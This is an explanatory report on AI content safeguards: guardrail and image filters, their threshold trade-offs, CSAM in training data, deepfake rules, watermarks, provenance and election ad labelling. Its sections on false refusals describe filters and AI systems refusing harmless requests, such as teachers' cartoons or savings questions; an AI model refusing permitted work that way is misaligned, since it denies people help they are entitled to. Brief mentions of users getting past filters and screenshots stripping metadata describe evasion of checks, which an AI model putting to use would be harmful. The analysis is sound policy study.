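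Amazon Bedrock customers could adjust the strength of four filters, for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, and could also deny topics by describing them. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its online assistant to offer investment advice. The bank's developer names the topic "Investment advice" and defines it, roughly, as questions, guidance or recommendations about managing or allocating money to earn a return or reach a financial goal. Bedrock then checks both the user's question and the model's answer against the definition.

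The same model could properly give investment advice in another company's application, since such advice is not harmful in the way a bomb recipe is. The example also shows how hard it is to write a good rule. Read literally, Amazon's definition covers a customer who asks whether to move money into a savings account, which most banks would gladly discuss. AWS's current documentation, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, has a narrower example, in which the bank blocks "illegal investment advice". That wording would allow the savings question, but the filter would have to distinguish legal from illegal advice.

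AWS did not publish error rates with the preview, so a bank that wanted to know how many savers' requests the settings would block had to test them itself.

### The trade-off in setting a threshold

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the product blocks a request. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and blocks 2% of the rest, it misses 250 harmful prompts and blocks 19,900 harmless ones. The filter classifies about 98% of the prompts correctly, but about 81% of those it blocks are harmless.

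The developer can make the filter looser or stricter. With invented but plausible rates, the results might look like this:

| Setting | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.3%, or 2,985 | 1,000 | 43% |
| Middle | 95% | 2%, or 19,900 | 250 | 81% |
| Strict | 99% | 8%, or 79,600 | 50 | 94% |

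Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one blocks 750 more harmful prompts and about 17,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 23 harmless prompts for each harmful one. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks only 200 more harmful prompts, along with about 300 harmless ones for each. Refusing 300 homework questions may be justified if it stops one person from making a chemical weapon, but not if it stops one crude insult. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, as Bedrock's customers could do.

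The mistakes look numerous because harmful prompts are rare. If half of the million prompts were harmful, the middle setting would block 475,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be mistakes. Test sets often have a similar balance. About 48% of the prompts in Meta's dataset for Llama Guard broke Meta's rules. A high score on such data is a poor guide to how many harmless prompts a filter will block in a product where nearly all prompts are harmless.

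Adding more filters doesn't remove the trade-off either. Suppose the chatbot had two filters, both on the middle setting, that made mistakes independently, and either could block a prompt. They would miss only about a dozen harmful prompts, but they would block about 39,000 harmless ones. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, a developer needs a more accurate classifier, such as the one OpenAI got by correcting its labels. All these calculations also leave out any change in people's behaviour in response to a filter, and determined users got past every kind of filter described here.

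### How often the filters refused harmless requests

Companies have published far less about false refusals than about harmful outputs. The 10.4% figure for DALL·E 3 comes from one classifier on one set of images, and it doesn't measure the share of ordinary ChatGPT users who were wrongly refused. Many of the flagged images may have been unusually difficult cases.

The public-figure test on prompts from DALL·E 3's trial users is closer to real use. The system refused nearly 63% of these prompts. OpenAI noted that they asked for public figures less explicitly than the prompts GPT-4 had written, so the system may have refused some people who had no public figure in mind. OpenAI did not report how many.

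The number of false refusals also depends on the policy. OpenAI's policy in 2023 was to avoid depicting public figures altogether, so refusing a teacher's harmless cartoon of a president counted as a success in its test. Someone who thinks the teacher should get the cartoon would count that refusal as an error, and a better classifier could not correct it.

People now generate many more images. They create 4 billion a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of that many harmless requests, it would block about 80 million a week. OpenAI published detailed results for its image filters in 2026, but the tests used prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, so they can't show how often the filters block harmless requests.

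### What the products use in 2026

OpenAI still checks requests before generating an image and checks the image afterwards, but it has replaced many of the tools that do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "safety reasoning model" that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. This model checks the user's text and images, then the finished picture. In the next version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, language models also compare each request with the policy before it reaches the image generator. Llama Guard and Bedrock's denied topics used a similar method on a smaller scale in 2023.

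OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 has some of the best available evidence on whether layered filters miss the same images. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from hostile prompts, and 685 of them broke its rules. The image check caught 87.3% of those and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Only 27 images, or 3.9%, got past both. About 20 would have got through if the two checks had made their mistakes independently, so the second check added nearly as much protection as an independent one would have.

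On another set of hostile prompts, OpenAI found that users would have seen an unsafe image in 1.09% of cases with one Images 2.5 model, 1.41% with the other, and 1.64% with Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. The rates for the two newer models ranged from zero for extremism to about 3% for help with wrongdoing.

OpenAI also trained Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones when it uses a mode that reasons before drawing, a technique OpenAI calls safe completions. In this mode, 6.7% of the images made from hostile prompts broke the rules before any filter acted, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the rule-breaking images in the reasoning mode, so after filtering both modes were safe about 99% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions for its chatbots,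 including for users under 18. The technique makes a mistaken judgement less harmful because an innocent user still gets something, but it may not be what the user wanted, as with the earlier example of uninvited people in the kingdom of potatoes.

As its models have improved, OpenAI has had to guard against more risks. In 2023, red teamers found DALL·E 3's diagrams of weapons and dangerous molecules too inaccurate to be of much use. By April 2026, a bioweapons expert judged that a few pictures from Images 2.0 were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI responded with a separate policy on biological risks, which its safety model applies to every image.

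Amazon has also added filters for misconduct and for attempts to manipulate the model to the four that AWS originally offered, and the filters now work on images as well as text. Customers can mask personal data and check answers against source documents or logical rules. They can also still block a fixed list of exact words, which works well when the word itself is the problem, as with profanity or competitors' names.

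OpenAI sets out its principles for chatbots in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI wrote that an earlier version covered all the reasons its models should refuse a user or developer. That version also embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

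The version of 29 October 2026 relies more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The guidance is now organised under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

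OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec is weak evidence of a new approach to refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute prohibitions had not changed, and the document still consisted of principles and rules for action, unlike Anthropic's equivalent for Claude, which emphasises character. The detailed guidance that OpenAI dropped was mainly about style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The change is clearer when the Model Spec is compared with ChatGPT's instructions from 2023, which specified how many adjectives should replace Picasso's name.

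Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found that frontier developers around the world had begun to publish similar documents, with little independent guidance on how to do it well. A published policy at least lets outsiders argue about whether the teacher should get the cartoon, which they could hardly do with a secret blocklist. But publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and its image products still check every picture with a separate safety model before the user sees it.

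## What was done about sexual images and fakes of real people?

A filter like DALL·E 3's checks only pictures made through the company's own product. In late 2023, two investigations found sexual images of children in places such a filter could not check, a hidden forum and the training data of a popular image generator. Britain, Australia and India took steps in the same months. The enforceable duties fell on search engines and online platforms, while developers of image generators received little more than encouragement.

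### What the two investigations counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, received its first reports of AI-generated ones in 2023. It decided to count every AI-generated image posted that September on one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who its users are.

The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reports that staff found 20,254 images and set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108, a little under half a minute per image, and judged 2,978 illegal.

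Existing British laws covered these images. A 1978 act applied to 2,562 of them, which were realistic enough for the courts to treat like real photographs. The other 416 fell under a 2009 act that covers drawings and cartoons. Some of the images on the forum showed real children, including known victims of past abuse, according to the IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023).

These numbers shouldn't be scaled up to the whole internet, because the IWF looked at only one forum, where a few prolific members had posted much of the material. Such images were still rare elsewhere. Apart from the forum study, the IWF found illegal AI-generated images at 51 web addresses in 2023, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. It had found abuse images of all kinds on more than 255,000 web pages the year before.

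The other investigation examined the data used to train the models. The German nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, began examining the list in September 2023 after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions.

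Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes several ways to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The main one was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a kind of fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Thiel concentrated on entries that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and examined more than 32 million, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves and sent matches to a Canadian child-protection centre for confirmation where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outsiders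 confirmed 1,008.

In his report, Thiel called the confirmed number "a significant undercount". LAION (2024) disputed later claims of many thousands. It compared its dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and with those from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It called that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead.

That seems too confident, because the comparison could find only images that somebody had already catalogued. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone resizes the picture. The true number may well be higher than 2,236, though nobody has shown that it is much higher. It is a tiny share of the dataset in any case, with confirmed cases making up about one link in 5.8 million.

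### Why the training data matter, and why filters were not enough

Even a tiny share is serious, because each image records a crime and is illegal to possess. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

The effect of the images on the models is less certain. Thiel judged that they probably had some influence on what a model produces, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can combine ideas it has learned separately. He was more worried about repeated copies of one picture, since they could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Cleaning the data is therefore worth doing for the victims' sake, but it can't guarantee that a model will be unable to produce illegal images. It also doesn't fix existing models, because deleting a link from a dataset doesn't change weights already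 trained on it.

The developers of a later version of Stable Diffusion filtered unsafe images out of its training data, but many users disliked the result and an older version remained popular, according to The Register. Stability AI replied that another company, Runway, had released the older version and that Stability AI had disagreed with that decision. It added that it filters prompts and finished images.

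Such filters work only where the company runs the model. Somebody who runs downloaded weights can leave the filters out, and the company then can't see the prompts, close an account or take the file back. By then anyone with a laptop could run and adapt an image model, as Gupta (2024) pointed out. The IWF warned that offenders could work offline with no chance of being detected.

Other proposals dealt with where people get models and data. Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion for download, Fortune (2023) reported, and asked anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them. The IWF wanted search engines to drop links to models associated with abuse images, and regulators to oversee models before release. It also asked the British government to let it inspect training datasets, two months before Thiel reported his findings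 on LAION-5B.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day it learned of the report. It complained that Stanford had told the press first, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Eight months later it published a cleaned version and urged everyone to switch to it. LAION had used filters against abuse images when it built the dataset, but it now concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. It said developers should also check their data against lists of known abuse images.

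### A statement, a code and two advisories

Britain responded with a joint statement, which 33 organisations, governments and individuals signed as a result of an event held by the IWF and the Home Office. The event took place on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Joint Statement* (2023) commits the signatories to work together, and encourages "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce the capabilities that offenders might exploit. It sets no deadline or specific duty, and the IWF's *UK Policy work* describes it as not legally binding. It also gets the IWF's count slightly wrong, saying that 11,108 images were shared on the forum, when that was the number analysts assessed.

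The statement gives companies at the frontier a "particularly strong responsibility", but none of the seven companies that had made promises at the White House in July signed it. LAION and Stability AI signed it a few weeks before Thiel's report.

Australia went much further, but for far fewer products. Under its Online Safety Act, industry associations draft codes, which become enforceable if a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. In June 2023 the commissioner held back the code for search engines because Microsoft and Google had announced plans to add generative AI to theirs, according to eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*. The industry had to rewrite it. The new version covers Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, among others, the Australian government announced. It took effect in March 2024, with penalties of up to A$780,000 a day, AAP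 reported.

The revised text, eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2023), counts an AI-written answer or an AI-generated picture as a search result. A search company must block known abuse images and make sure its AI features don't return any. It has to test its algorithms regularly and use safeguards such as classifiers or red teaming. It must also assess any new feature that significantly increases the risk before launching it. The first risk review had to consider the data behind the AI features, so Australia was asking about training sets three months before Thiel's report came out.

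The code applies only to search engines, however, so a chatbot inside Bing had to comply but the same model in a separate app did not. It leaves standalone AI tools to other codes or standards, and two of the eight that Australia had planned were still outstanding at the end of 2023, according to eSafety's *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia’s world-leading industry codes commence*.

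India was more concerned with deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people. On 7 November its IT ministry told large social networks to make reasonable efforts to identify them, and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries* (2023). A second advisory on 26 December went to all "intermediaries", the legal term for services that carry other people's content. As MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024) sets out, they had to:

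- tell users what is forbidden when they register, and remind them at every login
- find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes
- give victims a simple way to complain
- keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

These advisories drew their legal force from rules India adopted in 2021. If someone complains about a nude, sexual or impersonating image of themselves, including a faked one, the platform has 24 hours to remove it. For most other forbidden content it has up to 36 hours. A platform that fails to comply loses its legal immunity for what users post, and the authorities can prosecute it.

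The advisories were therefore mainly a warning that the government meant to use its existing powers. The IT minister had also announced plans for regulations aimed specifically at deepfakes, but there was no draft by the end of the year, and the ministry did not share the full December advisory, as JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) reported. Platforms had to deal with fakes once they were online, but neither advisory required image generators to refuse to make them.

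### From the pledges of 2024 to the Grok dispute

In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and the nonprofit Common Crawl further promised the White House that they would choose their training data responsibly and protect it from image-based sexual abuse, meaning intimate images, real or fake, made or shared without consent. Common Crawl's pledge was relevant because LAION had built its dataset from the nonprofit's web archive. The five companies also promised to test their models for the problem and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate, but each company decides for itself what is appropriate. Stability AI and Elon Musk's xAI were not among the six.

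Congress then passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. India's rules had already allowed only 24 hours. The act applies regardless of which model made the image, so it covers images from downloaded models once they are online, but it does not require developers to build filters.

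The abuse images have spread beyond hidden forums. By October 2024 the IWF had received more reports of AI-generated abuse material in six months than in the previous twelve, and 99% of it was on the open web, according to The Independent's *AI-generated child sex abuse content increasingly found on open web*. In 2025 IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). These figures depend partly on where the charity looks, and they don't include which models people used.

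The Grok dispute is better evidence about voluntary safeguards because it did not involve downloaded models. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people can use directly on Musk's social network X. In January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using Grok to undress pictures of real people and to make sexualised images of children. X replied that it would punish users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishment is a safeguard after the fact, but a company that runs its own image generator can also check each prompt and picture first, as OpenAI was doing in 2023.

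xAI pledged to improve, but an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on its Grok platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This doesn't establish how many requests Grok refused, though it does suggest that the pledge had not been enough.

xAI had broken no promise to the White House, since it had never made one, and this is probably the greater weakness of voluntary safeguards. OpenAI's filters may work well, but they do nothing for a woman whose photograph somebody can upload to a less careful service. LAION's clean-up shows that a voluntary response can be quick and fairly thorough, but it came only after outsiders had found the images and the press was about to report them.

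Britain now relies more on its regulator. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The legal process has also been slow. In mid-October, nine months after opening its Grok investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it.

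## How were people meant to tell that a picture, recording or advertisement was made by AI?

A fake that gets past every filter may do less harm if people know it is fake. By the end of 2023, the technical methods companies had for identifying AI-generated pictures were hidden watermarks, signed metadata and detectors trained on a company's own output. Platforms had also begun to tell advertisers and video makers to disclose realistic fakes. Nearly all of these measures relied on whoever made the picture to cooperate. In the 2026 American midterm elections, most of the AI-made political advertisements that researchers found carried no disclosure.

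### A watermark in the pixels

Google DeepMind launched its watermark, SynthID, on 29 August 2023 as a trial for a limited number of businesses that used the image generator Imagen through Google's cloud service. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) explains that SynthID consists of two models. One makes slight changes to a new image's pixels that people can't see, and the other scans images for those changes. Google trained the models together, both to detect the watermark correctly and to keep the picture looking the same. These goals conflict because a stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to see.

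Cropping a picture can remove a logo in its corner, and resizing can destroy some older invisible watermarks. SynthID's watermark could survive colour filters, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. Gowal and Kohli conceded that it wasn't foolproof against "extreme image manipulations", but they published no error rates, so a newspaper could not know how much editing would make the watermark undetectable.

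The scanner gave one of three results: watermark detected, possibly detected or not detected. "Not detected" meant that Imagen was unlikely to have made the picture, not that the picture was real. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs would have got the same result as a genuine one if it came from Midjourney, or from a downloaded model whose user had left out the watermarking step.

### A signature attached to the file

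Provenance metadata can carry much more information than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. They can show who made a picture, when, with what tools and whether AI was involved.

Suppose a campaign publishes a photograph of its candidate at a rally. The campaign's software writes the record, computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is the campaign's and that the image still matches the fingerprint. If somebody edits the photograph to add handcuffs, it will no longer match the signed fingerprint.

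A forger can easily evade the metadata record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. That file looks like the many ordinary pictures that never had a record. Metadata can also be lost by accident when people edit a file, as Gowal and Kohli point out in arguing for a watermark that stays in the pixels.

Credentials are more useful for proving that something is authentic than for exposing a fake, because a missing signature would be suspicious only if nearly all genuine photographs had one. Even a valid signature proves only where a photograph came from, and a campaign can sign one that is staged or misleading.

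### A detector, and why 99% accuracy can mislead

OpenAI tried a third method, a classifier that judges from the image itself whether DALL·E 3 made it. The classifier needs nothing attached to the file, so a screenshot doesn't defeat it. In October 2023 OpenAI reported that in early internal tests the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing, compression or pasting parts of real photographs over small areas.

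Even with these figures, a flag may not settle whether a picture is fake, because when fakes are rare, many of the flags are false alarms. A chatbot's filter has the same problem when harmful prompts are rare. If 1,000 out of 100,000 unmodified images are from DALL·E 3 and the classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds, it flags 990 of them and 990 of the others, so half of the flagged images are not from DALL·E 3.

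In general, if *p* is the share of images that come from DALL·E 3, *h* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other images that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged image really is from DALL·E 3 is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With 99% and 95% accuracy on both kinds of image, this gives:

| Share of images from DALL·E 3 | Chance that a flag is right, unmodified images | Chance that a flag is right, modified images |
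|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |

The real classifier may have done better than this. OpenAI published a single accuracy figure for each test, without separating missed fakes from false alarms. A website would most need to know the false alarm rate, because a classifier with very few false alarms would be much more trustworthy when fakes are rare.

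The table also suggests that a detector is useful for checking pictures that are already suspect. A picture editor who receives an anonymous photograph of a politician in handcuffs has reason to doubt it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it came from DALL·E 3, a flag from the 95% version raises that to about 89%, which is a good reason not to print it. If the same detector were run on every holiday photograph on a social network, most of its flags would be wrong.

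OpenAI at first kept its classifier as an internal tool and warned that a positive result meant only that an image was "likely" to be from DALL·E. A negative result was even less informative, since the picture could have come from any other generator. None of the three tools, as companies presented them that autumn, covered cloned voices, so people had less help judging a suspicious recording than a suspicious picture.

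### What the platforms asked for

The platforms needed rules that they could apply to any technology, and they needed them before the 2024 elections. In a prominent example from the American campaign, Ron DeSantis, who was seeking the Republican nomination, had already used an AI-generated image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government health adviser, and his side had also released a simulation of Trump's voice, according to Social Media Today.

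Google acted first. Its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts" real or realistic-looking people or events, with a notice placed where people were likely to see it. Meta's *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023) announced a similar rule for Facebook and Instagram on 8 November, which applied worldwide and also covered advertisements about social issues. The same month, YouTube, which Google owns, said in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* that it would require disclosure of realistic synthetic video on any subject, not just in advertisements.

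| Company | What triggered a label | Who had to act | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An election ad with synthetic images, video or sound that misrepresented realistic people or events | Verified election advertisers, in regions where Google requires verification | Mid-November 2023 |
| Meta | A political or social-issue ad with realistic images, video or sound, digitally made or altered to show something that didn't happen or someone who doesn't exist | The advertiser declared it and Meta added the notice | 11 January 2024 |
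| YouTube | Realistic video that was altered or synthetic | The uploader declared it and YouTube added the label | 18 March 2024, when YouTube introduced the tool |
| Microsoft | Nothing, since signing was optional | Campaigns that wanted to sign their own material | Spring 2024, as a private trial |

Both Google's and Meta's rules would have required a disclosure on an ad with the fake photograph of the handcuffed politician. Both companies exempted edits that made no difference to an ad's claims, such as brightening or cropping a real photograph. Meta's rule applied to any digital method, so a forger using ordinary photo-editing software had the same duty as one using an image generator, which seems sensible because the deception is the same.

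YouTube planned a label in the video's description and a more prominent one on the player for sensitive subjects such as elections and wars. Its final rules exempted clearly unrealistic content, animation, special effects and AI used only to help with production, according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024). Meta's notice was easier to miss. Users would see it when they clicked on an ad, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS (2023), and most people presumably scroll past without clicking.

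*Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) sets out five measures. The first was a service that let campaigns attach Content Credentials to their own images and videos. Smith and Hutson called these "digital watermarking credentials", although the technique is signed metadata. Microsoft also offered campaigns advice on AI, gave election authorities a direct line to its security staff and promised to direct Bing users to reliable voting information. Finally, it endorsed a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators that would ban deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for satire and news.

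The credentials helped candidates show that a video was genuine, but they did not label fakes made by other people. In 2024 Microsoft extended the free trial to European parties and to newsrooms, and added a phone app for signing photographs as people took them and a public website for checking files. Microsoft acknowledged in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* that credentials alone were "not a panacea" for deepfakes.

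The rules for advertisers and uploaders all had the same weakness, because they relied on the people most likely to deceive to apply the label. Meta could reject an ad and penalise repeat offenders, and YouTube could remove videos or cut a creator off from its revenue-sharing programme, but only after noticing that a label was missing. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) simplified the advertiser's job to ticking a box, after which Google itself generates the notice in some formats, such as ads that play during videos. This made disclosure easier, but a dishonest advertiser could still leave the box unticked.

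YouTube has since come to rely even less on uploaders' honesty. If an uploader doesn't disclose AI use and YouTube's systems detect it, YouTube may now add the label itself, and the uploader can't remove it when the company is highly confident. YouTube also labels less realistic material, such as animated characters, though in a less visible position. Automatic detection brings back the problem of false alarms, and YouTube's page gives no error rate.

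### What governments required

The White House promises of 2023 covered watermarks for sound and pictures but not text, and set no deadline. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, set the more ambitious goal that Americans should be able to determine when content is generated by AI "and when it is not". Determining that content was not generated by AI is much harder, because the absence of a watermark proves little.

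Section 4.5 of the order, on synthetic content, gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect such content, and another 180 days to turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to instruct federal agencies on labelling and authenticating their own publications. This last step was meant to let people confirm that a government video was authentic, much as Microsoft's service did for campaigns. The section did not require AI companies to watermark anything. On that timetable, the instructions to agencies were due in June 2025, but President Trump rescinded the order that January.

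China's interim measures on generative AI, in effect from 15 August 2023, already legally required providers to label generated pictures and video. Ten days later, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a non-binding practical guide to doing so. It called for a visible notice, such as "generated by AI", and a hidden watermark in pictures, sound and video that named at least the service provider. The watermark might remain even if someone cropped out the notice. The guide also called for similar information in the files' metadata.

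On 1 September 2025 China replaced this advice with binding labelling rules, backed by a compulsory national standard. Services must add visible or audible labels to content, including text, that could mislead people, and put a record in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

The main addition is a duty on the platforms that distribute the content. They have to check the metadata of what people upload and tell viewers how strong the evidence is:

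- If the metadata identify the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata show nothing but the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

Using several categories suits the technology better than a plain yes or no. On paper, it covers files that have lost their record and uploaders who are dishonest. The last category depends on detectors, though, so some genuine photographs will be wrongly suspected. A service may also provide a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a log for at least six months, which gives the authorities somebody to trace, but the file can circulate without a visible warning in the meantime.

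The EU's rules on marking and disclosing AI content, in Article 50 of the AI Act, did not apply until 2026. Developers must make sure that synthetic sound, images, video and text carry a mark that software can read, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it was made with AI. A voter learns nothing from the mark unless her browser or social network reads it and shows her the result.

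Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems in every risk category. The title is aimed at businesses that had assumed the duties were delayed, because the EU had just postponed much of the rest of the Act. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, described Article 50 as "largely untouched" by the postponement. The exception concerned machine-readable marks. According to ComplianceHub, generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add them, while newer systems had to mark their output from the first day.

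FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the penalty for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to label content published before the rules applied. The software company Usercentrics points out that AI-assisted content is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. The last grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to know whether the marks survive ordinary use.

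### The 2026 midterms

The US Congress had not required a disclaimer on AI-made political ads, so the rules varied by state. By June 2026 more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label that people can see or hear, and Colorado and Washington also require one in the metadata. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, while Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Courts struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii for violating the constitutional right to free speech.

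The best evidence of what campaigns did comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It published several counts during the year:

| Count published or running to | Ads made at least partly with AI | Spending on them | Share with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
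| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The first count appeared in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the second in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). For the third, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gave the share that had one. The researchers had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. One count put the total after the election at $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

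Disclosure became rarer as the ads became more common. If the later lists added to the first one, only about 43 of the 187 ads found between May and October, or 23%, had a disclaimer. The published totals don't show whether campaigns grew less careful or the researchers got better at spotting undisclosed ads. In September, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so roughly 60% more was spent on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one.

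The true share with a disclaimer was probably even lower. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for visuals that looked AI-made, so they were more likely to miss well-made ads without a label. Their account of the method doesn't mention watermarks or metadata, even though they were working three years after SynthID and Microsoft's announcement.

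But an ad without a disclaimer didn't necessarily break a rule. The count includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, which the platforms' exemptions may well have covered. It also includes ads on broadcast television, where Google's and Meta's rules don't apply, and the ads ran in 34 states, some of which had no disclosure law. The Wesleyan Media Project doesn't specify whether it counted a notice added by a platform as a disclaimer. The figures are good evidence that voters mostly saw these ads without a warning, but much weaker evidence of how many advertisers broke the platforms' rules.

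Two videos from the Texas primaries show how haphazard labeling could be. A parody that portrayed President Trump as a baby carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no disclosure on an AI-generated attack video that Senator John Cornyn posted in January, which depicted his rival Wesley Hunt as a show dog. Neither video was likely to fool anyone. In the general election, an ad from the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton came closer to the fakes that people had feared in 2023. It showed his opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave.

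Enforcement was slow where a law applied. Oregon has required candidates to disclose AI in campaign ads since 2024. The first test of that law was an investigation into videos that Jonathan Lockwood posted during a Republican primary for Congress. He lost the primary in May 2026, and the investigation was still under way in July (OPB, 2026).

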